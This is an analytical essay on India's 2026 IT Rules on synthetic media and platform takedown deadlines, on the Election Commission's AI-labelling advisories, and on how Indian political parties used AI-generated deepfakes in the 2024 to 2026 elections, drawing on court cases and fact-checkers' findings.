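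Platforms also obey orders that they doubt. According to Amnesty International's *India*, MeitY told X on 18 March to block 12 accounts, and X complied before raising concerns that most of their content did not seem to break the law. That order came under Section 69A, not the three-hour rule. But Section 69A's procedure has more safeguards, so if X complied before objecting there, it is unlikely to resist orders under the three-hour rule. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that X has told scores of users since February that their posts are blocked in India, and that many of these posts were satire or came from opposition politicians.

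### When a platform may reveal who posted something

The disclosure clause, Rule 3(1)(ca)(ii)(III), is in a list of consequences that services must warn their users about. According to Freshfields, services must warn that unlawful synthetic media may lead to disclosure of a user's identity. According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026), the complainant must be a victim or someone acting for one, and disclosure must be "in accordance with applicable law". A neighbouring clause requires the service to take "expeditious and appropriate action" once it knows of a violation.

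Critics disagree about whether the clause requires platforms to disclose users' identities. The Internet Freedom Foundation wrote that it "mandates" disclosure, while WITNESS wrote that it "allows" it. WITNESS has the better reading, because a platform could respond in other ways, such as removing the post or suspending the account.

The ministry's explanation, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, is narrower still, providing for disclosure only "where required under applicable law" and with due process. If another law must already require disclosure, the clause adds nothing to a complainant's rights. But the rule's phrase "in accordance with" could also mean that a platform may disclose a name whenever no other law forbids it. The ministry's explanation does not bind courts, so they could still adopt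 this broader reading.

Speaking to Outlook India, Waghre asked, "If someone publishes satire about a politician, could a complaint trigger identity disclosure?" He suggested that the rule did not clearly require a court order. That is correct, and WITNESS adds that the platform need not notify the user beforehand or let them contest the decision. However, the clause covers only synthetic media, so it would not apply to a newspaper-style cartoon or a comedian's filmed impression.

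### The dancing chief minister

In September 2026 an Instagram account called AI Kavala posted an AI-generated video of V.D. Satheesan, chief minister of the southern state of Keralam, leading electricity board employees in a dance. The state was short of power, and the joke was that he was dancing with the people responsible for supplying it. According to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026), the post carried an AI disclaimer, was presented as entertainment and eventually passed 10 million views. Satheesan joked that he danced better than the film star Mohanlal.

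Suppose he had complained instead. The video almost certainly counts as synthetically generated information, because it shows a real person realistically enough to pass for a recording. Its disclaimer helps meet the labelling duty if it was prominent enough.

The original post is probably lawful, since the video doesn't appear to fall under the ban on deceptive synthetic media. The absurd scene and the disclaimer both count against deception. A dance is also very different from MeitY's examples of banned material, which include invented statements by real people and fabricated recordings of riots, attacks or election violence. A copy with the disclaimer cropped out would be harder to defend.

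Satheesan could get the video removed without winning that argument. He could complain under the two-hour rule, which covers impersonation "including artificially morphed images", because the video put his face on another body. Instagram could answer that an openly labelled parody does not impersonate anyone. But it would have two hours to decide and would risk its safe harbour if a court disagreed, so removing the video would be the cautious choice. An authorised officer of his own state government could also send a three-hour notice if they could name a law the video broke.

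Disclosure of the creator's identity is less likely. Instagram would first have to find a violation of the rules on synthetic media, and a labelled, non-deceptive video does not violate them. Satheesan would also have to qualify as a victim, and the disclosure would have to comply with other laws. If Instagram did find a violation, it could satisfy its duty by taking the video down. So, to answer Waghre's question, a complaint could start the process, but on a fair reading it should not end in disclosure here. The danger is that the platform decides these points without a judge or any input from the person it might expose.

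The two-hour rule is a more immediate threat to satirists than the disclosure of their identities, because removal requires fewer steps and the rule has no exception for parody.

### The court challenges

LiveLaw and the Youth Congress have gone to the Delhi High Court over mandatory automated blocking. On 19 November the court issued notice on LiveLaw's petition to have its two reels restored, LiveLaw (2026) reported. The notice requires the other side to respond and does not indicate who will win. Manu Jain, the Youth Congress's social media head, filed his petition against Meta and two ministries on 25 November. Meta opposed it on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027.

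Two older petitions challenge the notices themselves. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani asked the Bombay High Court to strike down the Sahyog portal and Rule 3(1)(d), according to Bar & Bench's *Kunal Kamra and Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani move Bombay High Court*. They filed on 4 February 2026, when the limit was still 36 hours, six days before the ministry announced the three-hour limit. On 11 September the court adjourned both petitions without setting a new date, according to Benwal (2026) in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*.

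X had already lost a similar case in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. It had argued that the government could block content only through Section 69A, and it planned to appeal, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025).

Critics of the secrecy had more success in October 2026, when a High Court held that natural justice requires notice to affected users. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) pointed out that the rules contain no such requirement. Notice would let people whose posts were wrongly removed find out who ordered the removal and challenge it, though it would not give platforms more time.

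### The proposal to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the new deadlines took effect, MeitY published another set of draft amendments, the Second Amendment Rules. Under the draft, a platform would have to obey the ministry's advisories, clarifications, directions, codes of practice and similar documents to keep its safe harbour. The draft would also extend the code of ethics for news publishers to ordinary users who comment on current affairs, according to Human Rights Watch.

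The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural", according to The Tribune's *Union government proposes IT Rules amendments* (2026). That description is hard to accept for the advisories, which until now have not been binding. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights group, argued that platforms would respond by removing lawful speech, particularly criticism of the government. Its reasoning closely resembles Waghre's argument about liability, though he was speaking in February about the rules already announced, not this draft.

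Under the draft, an intermediary could lose its safe harbour if it ignored an advisory like the March 2024 one on "unreliable" AI models. The clause had not taken effect by late August.

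## The Election Commission's labelling advisories and what parties did

The Election Commission has also issued advisories on synthetic media, but to political parties rather than platforms. These advisories are the main subject of Waghre's January 2026 essay. He thinks many of the measures look reasonable on a plain reading, but objects that parties are keen to exploit synthetic media and that the Commission seems to lack both the capacity and the will to stop them.

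### The three advisories

| Date | Campaign under way | What the Commission told parties to do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | General election | Keep deepfakes off party accounts, remove any within three hours of notice and warn the person responsible |
| 16 January 2025 | Delhi state election | Label campaign material that AI generated or "significantly altered" |
| 24 October 2025 | Bihar state election | Make the label cover 10% of the display, name the creator, keep records and remove misleading fakes from official accounts within three hours |

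The first advisory came more than two weeks after voting started. It followed a Delhi High Court case in which the judges asked the Commission to consider the petitioners' concerns about deepfakes. The Commission pointed to existing laws and the Model Code of Conduct rather than creating a new offence. The Code is a set of campaign rules that applies once the Commission announces an election and has no statutory force.

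The Election Commission of India's press note *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) is unclear about when the three hours begin. In the heading, they begin with a fake "coming to their notice", which is the moment of posting if the party knowingly posted it. In the text below, they begin with someone "bringing it to their notice", so the party can wait for a complaint. Waghre points out that the Commission neither explained what counted as notice nor set up a way to give it.

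The January 2025 advisory did not fix the label's size or position. *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025* (Joy, 2025) quotes the three labels the Commission suggested: "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" and "Synthetic Content". The Commission treated them as interchangeable, so a party could use "Digitally Enhanced" for a video of a rival saying things they never said. Many viewers would take that label to mean that only the picture had been improved, for example with better lighting.

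The October advisory was more specific and used the 10% figure from the draft rules that MeitY had published two days earlier. According to *Contaminating level-playing field* (Joy, 2025), the label on a video had to be at the top of the screen, and parties had to keep creator details and timestamps in case the Commission asked for them. Parties could name the creator in either the caption or the metadata. The metadata option is weak because a voter watching a clip on a phone won't normally see the metadata.

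Waghre writes that this advisory also banned using a person's identity, voice or likeness without consent. Joy reports narrower wording, which covers content that is unlawful, misrepresents a person without consent and is likely to mislead voters. Under that wording, a party could still publish an obvious AI caricature of a rival if it carried a label.

The advisory applies to all elections until further orders, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025). But the label is compulsory only on material for "campaigning purposes", and the Commission did not say when campaigning starts or set a specific penalty for leaving the label off. MeitY later dropped the 10% figure from its binding rules, but the Commission's officials kept it. Deccan Chronicle reported that Tamil Nadu's chief electoral officer repeated it to parties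 in April 2026.

### What parties posted in 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals endorsed an open letter urging parties to commit publicly to not creating deceptive synthetic media. Waghre reports that no party made the commitment. That March, the Internet Freedom Foundation and two other digital rights groups asked the Commission to make platforms label AI content, in a separate letter printed in SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI* (2024). The Commission first asked for labels ten months later, and directed its request to parties rather than platforms.

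The parties' silence over the open letter proves little by itself, because a cautious party lawyer might advise against a promise that critics could apply to every volunteer's post. The parties' later conduct is better evidence. During the 2024 campaign, a party representative shared a synthetic video of a film actor praising the opposition Indian National Congress. The head of the IT cell of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Modi's party, tried to dismiss genuine videos as synthetic, which a labelling rule does not address.

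The most serious case in Waghre's essay occurred in Maharashtra in November 2024. On the eve of polling, between 10:58 and 11:04 pm, the BJP's official account posted what it said were leaked audio conversations implicating several people in a scam, including a member of a rival party. The fact-checkers BOOM and Logically Facts found that at least three of the clips appeared to be AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission had acted, and the posts were still online in January 2026.

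If someone had complained at once, the three-hour limit would have required the BJP to remove the clips by about 2 am, before the polls opened. But someone would first have had to show that the clips were fake. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024) describes how the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian verification service that Raina heads, checks a file. The unit runs it through several detection tools and sends it to outside experts if at least three tools indicate AI. The tools are less reliable for synthetic speech, especially when there is music or background noise. This may excuse the Commission's silence that night, but the Commission had more than a year afterwards to respond. The BJP could argue that nobody had given it proper notice, because the Commission never defined what counts as notice.

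The clips may have broken another rule, whether or not AI made them. Indian law bans the display of election material in the 48 hours before polling ends, and the Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) states that this silence period also applies to social media.

On 15 September 2025, the BJP's Assam unit posted a 31-second AI video depicting an Assam without the BJP, in which Muslims crowd the tea estates, the airport and the zoo. It ended by telling viewers to choose their vote carefully. According to Alt News' *Year in review* (2026), the unit deleted the video after criticism and police complaints, by which time it had around 5 million views. In December, the party's West Bengal and Delhi units posted similar material, including a clip that compared Muslims to pests.

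Waghre writes that few if any of these posts followed the labelling guidelines, but he rightly considers their message more important. The Assam video showed an imagined future, so a label would have told viewers little they didn't already know. In 2024 the BJP had made anti-Muslim campaign videos with conventional animation, which the AI advisories do not cover.

Opposition parties also used AI. On 27 January 2025, eleven days after the Commission asked for labels, the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which then governed Delhi, posted what it called the first video of Modi's "royal palace". Alt News found a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Other opposition content showed Modi's late mother criticising him. Waghre judges that the opposition has not used synthetic media in similarly divisive ways, and these examples support this. But AAP presented the footage as real, so its video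 was more plainly deceptive than the one from Assam.

Politicians have reacted differently to fakes depending on who is shown. In May 2024 the Kolkata police threatened people who had shared a synthetic dance video of Mamata Banerjee, then West Bengal's chief minister, calling the post "offensive, malicious, and inciting". Modi then described a similar video of himself as a "delight" and praised its "creativity in peak poll season". Waghre sees this as apparent one-upmanship and part of a selective attitude, since Modi called for restrictions on deepfakes before and after, most recently at the G20 summit in November 2025. A politician can enjoy a harmless joke and still want limits on fraud, so the contradiction is smaller than Waghre suggests. The police response is more troubling, because a dance video is unlikely to mislead any voter and a police threat may well stop people sharing satire.

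### Did parties lack the tools or the wish?

Alt News and BOOM reported that synthetic media made up only a small share of the false claims they debunked during the 2024 general election. Waghre attributes this to the limits of the technology and, to some extent, of the parties' capacity to use it, rather than to restraint. If he is right, parties will use more synthetic media as the tools improve. He concludes that neither detection nor regulation will address what political actors and "dysfunctional institutions" seek to exploit.

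The later figures fit this prediction. Alt News fact-checked seven AI-made images or videos in 2024 and 39 in 2025. India had a general election in 2024 and only two state elections in 2025, so the demand for political fakes should have fallen. The Commission also tightened its guidance twice in 2025. Better tools are the obvious explanation for the increase.

But the count is a rough measure of party conduct, because only 10 of the 39 cases involved parties, politicians or the media amplifying AI content as real. Some of the growth in fakes was also unrelated to elections. BOOM counted 22 debunks in an operation that mainly targeted Indian military leaders with false admissions about a conflict.

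The low share in 2024 has other possible explanations. Fact-checkers may have missed some AI-generated content. Raina's unit saw fewer deepfakes during the election but more videos with synthetic audio tracks, which are harder to detect. Parties may also have had little need for AI, since crude edits and ordinary animation served the same purpose.

Jadoun told Index on Censorship that his agency, which made personalised AI messages for politicians, turned down deceptive requests, though he was not sure every agency did. ElevenLabs, which sells voice-generation tools, banned a series of users after Raina's unit reported them.

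Parties' own use of AI in 2024 is the biggest problem for Waghre's explanation. He notes that campaigns used it for personalised outreach and to recreate dead politicians. A party that can clone a dead leader's voice can also clone a living rival's, so for audio, a lack of tools cannot be the full explanation, although cost may have mattered. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reports that by the 2026 campaigns, voice cloning and chatbots let parties reach millions of voters at a much lower cost.

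None of this shows that the parties restrained themselves, so Waghre's negative claim holds up fairly well, but his conclusion about detection and regulation is too strong. If suppliers' refusals kept some fakes out of the 2024 campaign, rules aimed at suppliers could do the same. The ElevenLabs bans began with detection. The Assam unit deleted its video after police complaints, which suggests that parties respond to legal risk, even if late.

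### The charge of partisanship and the replies

Waghre writes that episodes like the one in Maharashtra raise questions about whether the Commission is willing and able to act without partisanship. He also mentions wider allegations from critics and opposition parties, chiefly that hurried revisions of the electoral rolls have favoured the BJP.

The Commission has answered in general terms. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar told its media officers on 3 July 2026 that everything the Commission does is based on the Constitution and electoral law. He warned them about "false narratives" on social media and cited high turnout as proof of trust, according to *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026). He repeated the defence five days later, as *ECI Actions Based on Constitution and Electoral Laws* (2026) reported. High turnout is poor evidence of trust, because people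 who distrust the Commission may still vote. Neither the Commission nor the BJP appears to have replied to the specific charge about the Maharashtra clips.

Some evidence supports the Commission. Its advisories apply to every party, and Waghre himself mentions reports that in 2024 it wrote to the presidents of both the BJP and the Congress about violations of the code.

The timing of the January 2025 advisory looks worse, because it came days after Delhi Police registered a case against AAP over AI videos of Modi and Home Minister Amit Shah, one of which put BJP leaders' faces on film villains. Nothing comparable had followed the Maharashtra clips two months earlier. But Delhi Police answer to the national government, not to the Commission.

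The parties mostly accused each other. BOOM's *ECI Mandates Labels for AI-Generated Campaign Content* reports that AAP dismissed the BJP's complaints as politically driven. In November 2025, two months after the Assam video, Modi told BJP women organisers to be wary of their opponents' use of AI, according to The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026).

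### The state elections of 2026

Assam, Keralam, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry voted in the spring of 2026, when both the Commission's 10% label and MeitY's binding rules were in force. The Quint traced at least 19 AI-generated videos about these elections from January to April. Neither the accounts that posted them nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Several came from the official accounts of the BJP, the Congress and the DMK, then the ruling party in Tamil Nadu.

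Parties left the label off some official videos that only advertised manifestos and welfare schemes, where they had nothing to hide. This looks more like indifference to the advisory than an attempt to deceive. The sample is nineteen videos found by keyword search, so it cannot be used to estimate the rate of compliance.

The largest count comes from Assam. The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, an advocacy group based in the Netherlands, analysed more than 2,400 posts from November 2025 to early April 2026. According to BOOM (2026), it classed 432 of them as likely AI-generated, with over 45 million views in total. They included 31 deepfakes of Gaurav Gogoi, the Congress leader in the state. Some showed him singing Pakistan's national anthem or standing beside its army chief.

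A single Instagram account, Politooons, drew 40.2 million of those views. The foundation calls it a coordinated operation that pushed BJP-aligned themes, but lists it separately from the official accounts. The October advisory told parties to remove misleading fakes from their official accounts only, so even if every party had obeyed, most of the audience for AI content in Assam would have seen the same videos. The Commission depended on the platforms to deal with other accounts, and had also told them to act on misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of notice. The foundation found that Meta and X did not act on flagged content. Waghre had mentioned surrogate actors in passing as a further complication, but in Assam they seem to have been the main channel.

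The Election Commission of India announced on 19 April that more than 11,000 posts had led to action since 15 March, including takedowns, police cases, clarifications and rebuttals. The Commission did not say how many posts led to each type of action, how many involved AI or which parties had posted them. It did not name any party it had penalised for a missing label.

The foundation counted 119 breaches of the Model Code in Assam, 15 of them linked to the personal account of Himanta Biswa Sarma, the BJP chief minister. Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief* reports the foundation's claim that the Commission took no action on any of them. BOOM's account is more careful because it says only that none led to a public takedown, flag or penalty, and an outside group could not have seen a private warning. The claim is compatible with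 the Commission's figure of 11,000 posts, which covers all five elections. Without a breakdown, however, nobody can check whether the Commission treated the ruling party's posts like everyone else's.

In February the BJP's Assam unit posted a prominent AI-generated video of Sarma shooting at pictures of men in skullcaps. The video came down after a public backlash, and the foundation thinks the account removed it without any action by the platform.

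Seven more states are due to vote in 2027. Nanjappa (2026) reports in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* that intelligence agencies expect "anti-national elements" to spread deepfakes, with the highest risk in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur. In Maharashtra and Assam, official party accounts had posted some of the most contentious material.
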